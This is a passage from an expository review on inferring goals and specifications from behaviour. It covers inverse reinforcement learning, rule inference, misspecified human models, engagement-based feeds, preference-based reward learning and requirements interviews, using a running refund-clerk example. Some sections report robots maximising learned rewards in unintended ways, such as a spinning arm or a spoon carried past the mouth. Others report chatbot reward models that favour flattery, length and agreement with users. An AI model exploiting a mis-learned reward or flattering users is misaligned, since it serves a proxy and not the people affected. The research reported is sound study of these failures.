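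R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

As a small check, suppose a clerk can either refuse a refund at once or look up the order and then pay. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 2 for an open case, 10 for a case whose order the clerk has looked up, and 0 for a closed case.

| Step | R | γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open case: look up the order | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 7 |
| Order looked up: pay and close | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
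| Open case: refuse and close | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 |

Under R, looking up the order and paying is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and refusing is worth 5. Under R′, the totals are 7 + 0.9 × 0 = 7 and 3. Both are lower by 2, the value of Φ for an open case, because the other added terms cancel. The gap is still 4, so a noisily rational clerk chooses in the same proportions under both. Yet when the clerk looks up the order and pays, R puts all the reward on the payment and R′ puts it all on the lookup, so a reader who took the rewards to show what the clerk cares about would draw opposite conclusions from the two functions.

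Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the full extent of the ambiguity in the inferred reward for several kinds of data. Besides potential shaping, noisily rational behaviour leaves open how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes, because only the average affects the behaviour. In particular, an outcome that could not happen during the demonstrations can have any reward.

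Whether this is a problem depends on what developers do with the result. If the model of the person is correct, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that the inferred reward function ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. An agent that maximises R′ in the clerk's own setting therefore does just what it should. (A slightly wrong model of the person can lead to very large errors.)

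Problems arise when the agent works in a different setting from the clerk. Suppose the clerk's software always issued the payment once the order had been looked up, while the agent's software also lets it close the case without paying. The demonstrations don't show whether closing the case this way is good or bad. If the developers leave the reward for it at 0, an agent using R will still pay, because paying earns 10. An agent using R′ earns 7 for the lookup and then 0 whether it pays or not.

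Demonstrations in several settings can reduce the ambiguity. For example, if γ were 0.5, the two options would be worth 5 each under R, but 7 and 3 under R′, so R and R′ would no longer predict the same choices. Cao and colleagues prove that noisily rational behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to an added constant. They assume the reward depends only on the situation and the action. If it can also depend on the outcome, potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to continuous situations and actions.

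A perfect demonstrator is less informative than a fallible one. As *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, someone who always takes the best action reveals which action is best but not by how much. If a person instead picks A over B 73% of the time, their occasional choice of B reveals something about how strongly they prefer A.

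### Goals and irrationality

These results all depend on knowing how the person turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the planner, which turns R into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R) and has to infer both p and R from it.

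Behaviour alone places no restriction on the reward function R. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, even if it is only the planner that produces the policy whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that statements about what is never imply what ought to be. For the same reason, a log of what an agent did doesn't establish what it is required to do. Observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, since the planner can account for the behaviour in those too.

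Each row of this table perfectly explains the behaviour of a clerk who always splits large refunds. The first three are Armstrong and Mindermann's general constructions, and the last is the kind of explanation most people would give.

| How the clerk chooses | What the clerk wants | What an agent with that goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Reward 1 for whatever the clerk actually does, 0 for anything else | Copy the clerk |
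| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Reward −1 for whatever the clerk actually does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what the clerk does |
| Follows a fixed routine, whatever the reward | Reward 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Tries to do the right thing but gets impatient | A manager's approval for large refunds | Ask for approval |

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the data, does not rule out the first three explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying p to R produces the policy, so no pair that explains the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy itself. The first three explanations add only a line or two to a description of the policy, so they are among the simplest possible.

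The fourth needs more detail because it has to state how impatient the clerk gets, in which situations, and how much this changes each decision. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to include all such details.

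Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't rule out the opposite of the right answer. If (p, R) explains the behaviour, so does the hypothesis that the person has the goal −R and pursues it backwards, which is almost as simple because it adds only two minus signs.

### What the argument leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate explanations are among the simplest, and that the reversed goal is about as simple as the real one, for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short. They acknowledge that one can invent languages where this fails. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated, noting that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has found a simple method for separating goals from biases. Even if the conjecture is false, preferring simpler explanations would not rule out the reversed goal.

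The argument also covers only what people do, not how they decide. In the paper's poker example, Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated that his hand is probably weaker than hers. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is stronger. Her action is the same in both cases, but the steps of her reasoning would show which goal she had, provided we could tell what each step referred to.

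Inferring goals may still be possible despite this argument. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which cannot be learned from observation alone. They see "no reason for despair" and hope that a minimal set of these assumptions, with enough data, will make it possible to infer goals.

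Fairly weak assumptions can narrow the possible goals considerably. For example, assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the reversed goals. The noisily rational model includes this assumption, because a positive β makes better options more likely. But it also assumes that all mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a less rigid approach as a promising first attempt. It starts with a noisily rational planner, then lets the planner adapt to fit people's systematic errors.

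A direct statement can also help decide between the explanations. If the clerk says "a manager really ought to see these, but it takes too long", the fourth explanation becomes far more plausible. Talking is behaviour too, so one could always propose a planner that makes people say the opposite of what they want. Using the statement therefore requires assuming that people mostly mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann are wary of relying on people's accounts of themselves, which can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. But the clerk's statement counts as evidence if it is more accurate than chance, and it includes a judgement about what should happen, which the log lacks.

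### Inferring task rules

Some researchers infer logical rules from demonstrations instead of a reward function. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) illustrates one reason with a robot that must cross a grid of coloured tiles to reach a charging tile without touching lava. The researchers inferred a reward function from demonstrations, and the robot using it reached a charger safely. When they removed one charging tile, the robot using the same reward function went through the lava, because that path now had a higher total reward. A rule against touching lava would exclude that path regardless of its reward.

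Their method compares how often the demonstrations satisfy a rule with how often chance would. Let N be the number of demonstrations, p the share that satisfy the rule, and q the probability that someone acting at random would satisfy it. The rule's score is

N × [ p·ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)) ].

The expression in brackets measures how far p is from q, and the probability of the rule is roughly proportional to the exponential of the score. If all the demonstrations satisfy the rule, this exponential is (1 ÷ q)ᴺ. With five demonstrations, it is 2⁵ = 32 for a rule that random actions satisfy half the time, 100,000 for a rule that they satisfy a tenth of the time, and 1 for a rule that nobody could break. The miners' measure of confidence would be 1 for all three rules.

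The formula alone can't distinguish a rule from its opposite, since the score stays the same if we swap "satisfies" and "breaks" throughout. This is a small version of the reversed-goal problem. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues solve it by assuming that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance, so they discard any rule for which p is below q.

In the experiment, the robot already had the rules about charging and lava. A person gave five demonstrations to convey a further rule, that a robot which has stepped in water must dry off before it recharges. The program searched 930 candidate rules and found this one in about 95 seconds. It did not have to score every candidate, because if the same demonstrations satisfy two rules and one is stricter, the stricter rule always scores at least as high and the program can skip the other.

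The drawback of this preference for strict rules is that the strictest possible rule, which allows only the five recorded traces, would score highest if it were a candidate. The researchers' grammar for candidate rules excludes such rules, much as the choice of k limits what k-tails can produce. They also supplied the four tile colours that the rules could mention. The experiment shows that the method can work on one small task where people have already chosen suitable terms. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) later improved the calculation so that the running time no longer grows exponentially with the length of the demonstrations.

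Even after correcting for chance, the program can favour behaviour that is common but wrong. Suppose a clerk acting at random would split half of the large refunds. The actual clerks split 95 of 100, which gives the splitting rule a score of about 49. They obtained approval in only 5%, so the program would discard the approval rule as worse than chance, and the fraud rule would still gain nothing.

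*Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) scores specifications in a simpler way. Every specification is built from three kinds of condition: something must always hold, a subtask must eventually be complete, or one subtask must come before another. Each additional condition that a demonstration satisfies doubles the specification's likelihood. One demonstration that violates the specification cancels out four that satisfy it. The program starts with a prior probability for each specification and reports how probable various specifications are after the demonstrations.

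Shah and colleagues tested this on a simulated navigation task and on setting a real dinner table, where they knew the correct specification. On both tasks, the inferred and correct specifications were over 90% similar, measured as the number of conditions they share divided by the number that appear in either. Shah and colleagues consider extra ordering conditions in the inferred specification fairly harmless, since a robot that obeys them still sets the table correctly. However, a monitor that enforced them would raise false alarms whenever someone did the task in another acceptable order. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021), Shah and colleagues extended the method to use examples that people have labelled unacceptable, which can count against such conditions.

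An inferred specification can easily include conditions that the task does not require. If a teacher places the dishes before the cutlery in ten demonstrations, the doubling rule multiplies the likelihood of "dishes before cutlery" by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, guard against coincidence in a box-packing task by keeping a rule only if the demonstrations had less than a 5% chance of satisfying it by accident. But an order can be deliberate or habitual without being required. *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019) uses the same table-setting example and recommends that the robot allow for both possibilities by planning with several specifications and their probabilities. Further demonstrations would settle the matter only if the teacher sometimes put the cutlery down first.

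## How errors and habits in behaviour enter an inferred specification

A teacher who always lays the dishes first adds a fairly harmless rule to the specification a robot infers. More damaging errors can arise when developers misunderstand how a demonstrator turns goals into actions, or when people do things they regret or want an agent to behave differently from themselves. They can also arise when something irrelevant accompanies good behaviour throughout the record, or when the people in the record are not the people the agent will affect.

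### A wrong model of the person

Inverse reinforcement learning depends on a model of how people turn rewards into behaviour. Skalse and Abate asked how much the inferred reward function can differ from the true one when that model is slightly wrong. They measured this difference on a scale from 0, where both functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders.

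*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a wrong value of β, the person's reliability, only rescales the rewards. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the error does no harm on this measure.

A wrong discount factor is more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed factor differs at all from the person's own, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to lie within 0.5 of the true one, a distance they consider very large. The same holds for any error in the assumed effects of the person's actions.

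The refund clerk from the potential-shaping example shows why. With the true discount factor of 0.9, looking up an order and paying is worth 4 more than refusing. Taking β as 1, the developers can infer this difference from how often the clerk chooses each option. But they wrongly assume a discount factor of 0.89, so they look for rewards that produce a difference of 4 at that factor.

| Reward function | Look up | Then pay | Refuse | Lead of looking up at 0.89 | Lead at 0.9 |
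|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3.9 | 4 |
| Inferred, A | 0 | 10.11 | 5 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Inferred, B | 899 | −1,000 | 5 | 4 | −6 |

A and B fit the clerk's behaviour equally well, but an agent that maximised B with the correct factor of 0.9 would refuse every refund. Even if the developers' error were only 0.001, a reward function with numbers about ten times as large would do the same damage.

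Most developers would find B absurd and choose A. Skalse and Abate accept that their results might not hold if some reward functions are ruled out in advance, as long as the true one remains among the candidates. They also prove that a small error in estimating the behaviour, which is unavoidable with a limited log, can in the worst case almost reverse the ranking of policies.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too prove that the worst case is bad. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is a possible demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward function is far from the inferred one. However, this demonstrator has to deviate from the model at exactly the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in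 practice, and it is hard to imagine a real person with such a bias.

They then prove that the error stays small under an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this assumption,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × D.

D measures the gap between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions, and is 0 when they agree. Halving D halves the largest possible error. The more strongly the assumption holds, the larger the constant c is. The assumption does not always hold, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it.

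In their experiments, better models led to better inferences. Some simulated people moved around a grid with too low a discount factor, or underestimated the 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. In another test, ten real people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then tried models ranging from a nearly perfect player to the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred reward, and no small error in the model caused a large one in the reward.

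These experiments left only one number to infer, which was the horizontal position of the landing pad in Lunar Lander and the value of reaching the goal on the grid. A reward function like B cannot arise when only one number is unknown, which probably explains why even a wrong discount factor did little harm on the grid. The models also improved in a way that real attempts to model people may not, because each change brought them directly closer to the right answer.

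Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, and use a measure of error that can be tiny for two reward functions that rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues' result is still reassuring for developers who know the form of the goal and need only a weight or two, but much less so for developers who want to find out from a log what clerks care about.

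Recent research tries to correct particular mistakes in the model, such as treating records as complete when they often lack something the person could see. A doctor's sound decision may look poor because nobody entered the symptom behind it in the patient's file. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Benac, Hüyük and colleagues calculate the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal. Some of the 20 skipped lookups in the refund log might have such an explanation, since a clerk who already had the order open on another screen had no need to look it up.

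People's behaviour also changes as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that most methods assume fixed behaviour, and proposes a way to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a program to relate behaviour to rewards, using tasks whose rewards are already known. This avoids choosing a model of the person in advance, but somebody has to supply the rewards for those tasks.

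### Choices people regret

A party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to explain why people can spend hours on a website and regret it. Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self.

The user sees one item after another, such as posts or videos. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, it remains interested with probability q. While it is interested, an item is worth v on average, and every item costs W, the value of what the user could have done instead. This gives

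average session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − p·W ÷ (1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the items the reflective self wants to see, and the second covers those the user keeps viewing afterwards. If the average benefit is negative, the user stays away. Here are four feeds with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Average session length | Average benefit |
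|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Much harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

The second and third feeds have the same average session length, but the second gives the user four times the benefit. If the platform gradually raised p in the original feed, sessions would lengthen until they averaged 10 items at p = 5/6. By then the benefit would have fallen to 0, and any further increase in p would make the user quit.

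The platform in this model is meant to make its users happy, and goes wrong only because it treats long sessions as evidence of what they want. Avoiding all content that appeals to impulse would also be a mistake, because users may also value such content more on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of data beyond session lengths can help distinguish content that users value on reflection from content that appeals only to impulse.

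The noisily rational model cannot represent this conflict because it treats mistakes as random, while the impulsive self pulls in a consistent direction. Kleinberg and colleagues also have to decide which self's wishes count, and they choose the reflective self's. That choice is sensible in the potato chip example, but it is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say cannot be learned from observation.

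In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked at whether users' behaviour on Twitter (now X) conflicted with their stated wishes. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting how users would engage with them, such as whether they would reply or linger for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which set each came from.

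Twitter's ranking selected angrier tweets than the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings normally vary). Its tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. When the researchers asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, users preferred the ranking's tweets very slightly overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological list's by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with its ranking.

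Engagement was therefore a weak guide overall to what users said they wanted, and a misleading one for politics. This failure is more limited than the potato-chip comparison might suggest.

Milli and colleagues also built a third list for each user from the ten tweets that the user most wanted to see. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this list contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility. Partisanship and hostility fell mainly because the list dropped tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by what users say they want could therefore leave them with a more one-sided view of politics.

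The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents if the pool had contained more of them. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones, the list became much less hostile to the other side and no more one-sided. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The study also captured a single moment, so it can't show how either ranking would affect people over time.

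### Wanting something different from an agent

Even people with no regrets about their own behaviour may not want an agent to copy it. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, asked 15 students to drive through traffic situations in a simulator. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through some of the same situations in four simulated self-driving cars. One car reproduced the student's own driving, another reproduced a different participant's, a third drove aggressively and the fourth drove defensively. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that students would not recognise their own drive.

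On average, the students preferred a more defensive driving style than their own, as measured by factors such as distance from other cars and speed in turns. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own in at least one situation. A car that learned from their driving would often have been too aggressive for them.

The students did not realise this. In each situation, between 80% and 93% of them chose the style they *thought* was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% failed to identify which style was actually theirs. Asking them what they wanted might not have helped either, because if a student had answered "drive the way I do", the developers would have had to go back to the recordings. The useful answers came from letting the students experience several styles and rate them.

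The study was small, and the simulator did not move, which can distort a passenger's sense of speed. The statistical test appears to have treated several choices by the same student as independent. The preference also varied with the situation, and when a slow car ahead forced a lane change, the students on average chose a style more aggressive than their own. A single adjustment, such as making every recorded drive 10% more cautious, would therefore not have given them what they wanted.

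### Coincidences that look like goals

Instead of collecting demonstrations, developers can ask people to compare pairs of traces and then find a reward function that explains their choices, usually with the noisily rational model. A reward function can predict these choices very well and still reward the wrong thing. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They generated the preferences from a true reward function, so that they could check the learned one against it, and trained the learned one on 52,326 comparisons per task. They then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true reward.

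| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most of the feeding traces, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving further in that direction nearly always brought it closer to the mouth. The program learned to reward the direction instead of the closeness, so the robot took the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement coincided with slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the robot folded its arm and spun.

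The accuracy figures did not reveal the problem because the new comparisons involved the same sort of traces as the old ones. A robot trained to maximise the learned reward finds situations that score highly but that nobody compared. The spinning arm averaged 45.0 on the learned reward, while the robot trained on the true reward averaged 3.4. On the true reward, the spinning arm did far worse than that robot.

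The same thing could happen with refunds. Suppose reviewers compare cases in which the customer's card is closed, and prefer those in which the clerk phoned the customer. A reward for phoning any customer would explain all their choices, so the agent might phone every customer.

Missing information made the problem worse in another feeding experiment. The robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the program that learned the reward could observe the food, and 4.0% when it could not. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information harmed the inference, not the robot's ability to do the task.

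More comparisons did not reliably solve the problem. In the tests with noisy preferences, a reward function with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data. Penalising the robot for straying from the recorded behaviour also backfired. Removing irrelevant features from the data generally helped, as did adding a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch, but both remedies require someone who already knows which features matter.

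Developers of chatbots face the same problem when they train reward models, programs that score answers, on people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list, while changing as little else as possible. The reward models' choices between the two versions differed from the majority view of three people in 39.4% of cases.

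Slight leanings in the training data can apparently become strong ones in the reward models trained on it. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers used jargon, people chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the jargon tests. Further training on pairs that marked the exaggerated answer as worse only reduced disagreement across all five features from 39.4% to 32.5%.

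*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models and found that all of them favoured agreeing with the user, though the four newer ones did so much less than the older one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias shifts the pressure to others, because reward models rely on several irrelevant features that tend to occur together. It also cites evidence that two ways of correcting for length more than doubled the error rate on questions where people do prefer the longer answer. The program therefore has to distinguish cases where length is part of what people want from cases where it is a coincidence. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) adds tied comparisons, choosing those that most reduce the model's reliance on irrelevant features.

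### Whose behaviour the record contains

The refund log records what clerks do, but the shop and its customers bear the consequences. All the clerks have the same reason to avoid asking for approval, so adding more clerks to the log would cancel out random mistakes but not this bias. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that inferring rewards does not settle whose rewards to infer or how to combine them when people differ.

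A bias is easier to catch if someone outside the group can read what a program has inferred. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, turn choices between pairs of answers into a short list of principles in plain text. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model judges answers by written principles. Findeis and colleagues start from the judgements and work back to the principles in five steps:

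1. A language model sees two answers and the one a person chose, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. The language model applies each principle to all the pairs, and the program counts how often the principle picks the same answer as the person, picks the other one or does not apply.
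5. The program discards principles that do not help or that apply to less than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by right choices minus wrong ones and keeps the best few.

To check that the principles captured the data and not just the language model's own preferences, the researchers reversed people's choices in one dataset and ran the method on the result. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, agreed with 61% of the reversed choices it had not seen before when given the principles, compared with 34% without them. The principles therefore carried information about the choices, but summarised them only roughly, since the model still got 39% wrong.

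The researchers then generated 400 principles, picked out by hand those that suggested a bias, and tested them on about 13,000 choices from three datasets. In two of the datasets, people chose answers that the model judged "overly lengthy" about 57% of the time when the principle applied. In two, they chose numbered lists more than 70% of the time, although this principle applied to fewer pairs. People in one dataset often favoured neutral answers, while those in another tended to reject answers that put neutrality before information, so a rule inferred from the first group could be wrong for the second.

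Preferences can also differ between groups within a dataset. People born in one region ranked one language model unusually high, and people born in another ranked a different model unusually low. The principles inferred from their choices suggested that the first group liked concise answers and the second wanted more detail. The evidence is weak, because there were only 30 pairs for one group and 80 for the other, and the researchers tested the principles on the same pairs that produced them. If the difference is real, a specification inferred from both groups together might suit neither.

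Findeis and colleagues stress that a principle may match people's choices without being the reason for them, and that different lists of principles may explain the same choices equally well. Someone who picks an "overly lengthy" answer may want a fact that the shorter one leaves out. The list is therefore best treated as a set of hypotheses to check with people.

If clerks compared pairs of refund cases, the method might produce the principle "prefer cases that close without involving a manager". The shop's manager could read this principle and delete it, which she could hardly do with a weight inside a reward function.

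## Interviewing stakeholders and what they leave unsaid

The shop's manager can reject a bad rule because she knows its goals, which aren't in any log. Elicitation draws on that knowledge directly. But people mention only part of what they know, so analysts combine interviews with other techniques to uncover the rest.

### From choosing stakeholders to confirming the requirements

Analysts first have to work out whom to ask. *Systematizing requirements elicitation technique selection* (Carrizo, Dieste and Juristo) describes how an analyst prepares by studying the organisation, listing sources such as users, manuals and earlier specifications, and picking representative users. For the refund agent, the manager is an obvious choice, but the clerks know what happens when a card is closed, and customers lose money when a refund is wrongly refused.

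Stakeholders are easy to overlook. In Shaw's example, the developer of software that measures wafers in a semiconductor plant changed some data he had meant only for internal use. When other users complained, he learned that they had come to depend on the data.

Whom developers interview also affects what the problem seems to be. Shaw retells an account of eight experts who tried to solve malnutrition in Cali, Colombia, and each proposed a different solution. Nutritionists looked for the best diet that people could afford, agronomists wanted to grow more protein, and public health specialists wanted cleaner water. If the shop's developers spoke only to its accountants, they would probably get a specification for preventing losses.

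The analyst then prepares questions. A structured interview follows a fixed list, an unstructured one has no list, and a semi-structured one starts from a list and adapts it to the answers. Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, note that a fixed list can shut out new ideas, while having no list can leave out important topics. They also list common interviewing mistakes identified in earlier research, such as asking long or vague questions and asking stakeholders for solutions. For example, an analyst is more likely to learn the reason for a rule by asking "What worries you about large refunds?" than by asking "Should the agent have an approval button?"

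During the interview, the analyst has to listen, make sense of the answers and decide when to ask for more. Time is short, so breadth competes with depth. In *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux (2026) studied 22 interviews by graduate students who had received an hour of training. The students covered 14.5 topics on average but asked only 1.15 follow-up questions per topic, and they never got to about 31% of the questions they had planned. (Language models can now help with such interviews or conduct them.)

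Working through a scenario (a concrete case) from start to finish can reveal missing steps. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) describes a hospital statistician who explained that patients book check-ups by calling a number on the hospital's website. The analyst pictured a patient doing this and wondered how they would know which hospital's website to open. The statistician then added that the family doctor tells the patient which hospital to call. For the refund agent, the analyst might ask the manager what should happen when a customer wants $300 back and the card is closed.

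Analysts can also watch people work. This reveals steps that people perform without thinking, and departures from the official procedure. An analyst who sat beside a clerk for a morning would see the clerk look up each order, and might see the clerk split a large refund into two payments.

The analyst next relates the answers to one another in a goal model, which breaks broad goals into narrower ones until they are concrete enough to build. The shop's goal of preventing losses might lead to "a manager approves refunds above $200", and its goal of keeping customers happy might lead to "refunds arrive within a day". Putting both requirements in one model shows that they conflict when the manager is away for the weekend. The model doesn't show which goal should give way, so the analyst has to ask the stakeholders.

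Finally, the analyst writes the requirements down and reviews them with the people who supplied them. Shen and colleagues list ending an interview without a summary as a common mistake. A summary lets stakeholders correct what the analyst misheard, and reading it may remind the manager that clerks always look up the order. But people spot a wrong sentence more easily than a missing one. Turning the confirmed text into formal rules can also introduce errors.

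Analysts rarely go through these steps just once and in order. An answer may reveal a new stakeholder, or a scenario may invalidate a requirement that everyone had confirmed.

### Which techniques yield more

In *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006) combined the results of earlier experiments and concluded that interviews, preferably structured ones, appeared to be among the most effective techniques. Ranking, card sorting (arranging cards into groups) and thinking aloud while doing a task tended to be less effective. The analyst's experience did not seem to matter.

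Davis and colleagues also found no significant benefit from intermediate representations, such as diagrams drawn up during elicitation. This is a problem for anyone who recommends goal modelling, although a few experiments without a clear effect do not prove that these representations are no help. Davis and colleagues call their findings preliminary because researchers had not repeated most of the experiments.

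In *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques*, Dieste and Juristo (2011) found 564 publications and used 26 of them, which contained 30 studies of 43 techniques. They drew only 17 conclusions from the 100 separate results. These covered interviews, card sorting, thinking aloud and laddering, in which the analyst builds a hierarchy of concepts from a person's answers.

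The studies differed too much for a meta-analysis, which combines measured effects statistically, so the reviewers checked whether similar studies had results in the same direction. To do this, they had to decide what counted as similar. Dieste, Lopez and Ramos, in *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, treated laddering and hierarchical dichotomisation as the same because both produce trees, even though the second allows only two branches at each point.

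Their update added 13 studies from nine papers, and interviews again performed best overall, with laddering close behind. Two studies found that laddering produced fuller information than sorting, and a third found no difference. Only three of the nine papers contributed to the conclusions. The finding that interviews are easier to apply than laddering rests on two papers, one from *Marketing Letters* and one from *Wood and Fiber Science*. Both are about getting people to name the attributes of a product, which is quite different from finding out when an agent may issue a refund.

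The advantage of structured interviews over unstructured ones is also uncertain. Carrizo, Dieste and López, in *Identifying Moderator Variables Through Requirements Elicitation Experiments Limitations*, examined five experiments on interviewing, including one run by members of their own group. All five took place in laboratories, one used a single interviewee, and another had no correct answer to check the results against. The researchers still think experience may affect the outcome, despite the earlier finding that it did not appear to matter.

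Without a gold standard, an experiment can measure how much information a technique produces but not how much it misses. A long list of requirements may still lack the one about closed cards, and some of its entries may be false. The 17 conclusions also don't cover watching people work, so they give no reason to prefer interviews to observation.

Carrizo, Dieste and Juristo argue that analysts use interviews too often, partly because interviews are the technique they know best. They propose a framework that recommends techniques based on the analyst, the person providing the information, the problem and other circumstances. They report that using the framework captured more information about requirements than relying on open interviews. Where they found no evidence about how well a technique suited a situation, they used their own judgement.

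### Four reasons why needs go unsaid

People normally leave things out when they talk. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues point out in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that people can communicate efficiently because they don't spell out what they both already understand. Problems arise when one of them doesn't actually share that understanding.

Ferrari and colleagues build on this group's account of what must happen for an analyst to learn something relevant. The stakeholder must be able to bring the knowledge to mind, be able to express it, and actually express it, and the analyst must then understand it. If any of these steps fails, the specification has a gap, but the remedy depends on which step failed.

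*Unknown knowns* (2011) uses its title to mean knowledge that a person has but does not pass on. People cannot put some of this knowledge into words, or do not realise they have it. They leave some out by accident because they don't see its value, and hold some back for personal advantage. Other requirements are unknown to everyone in the interview. The refund shop could have examples of each.

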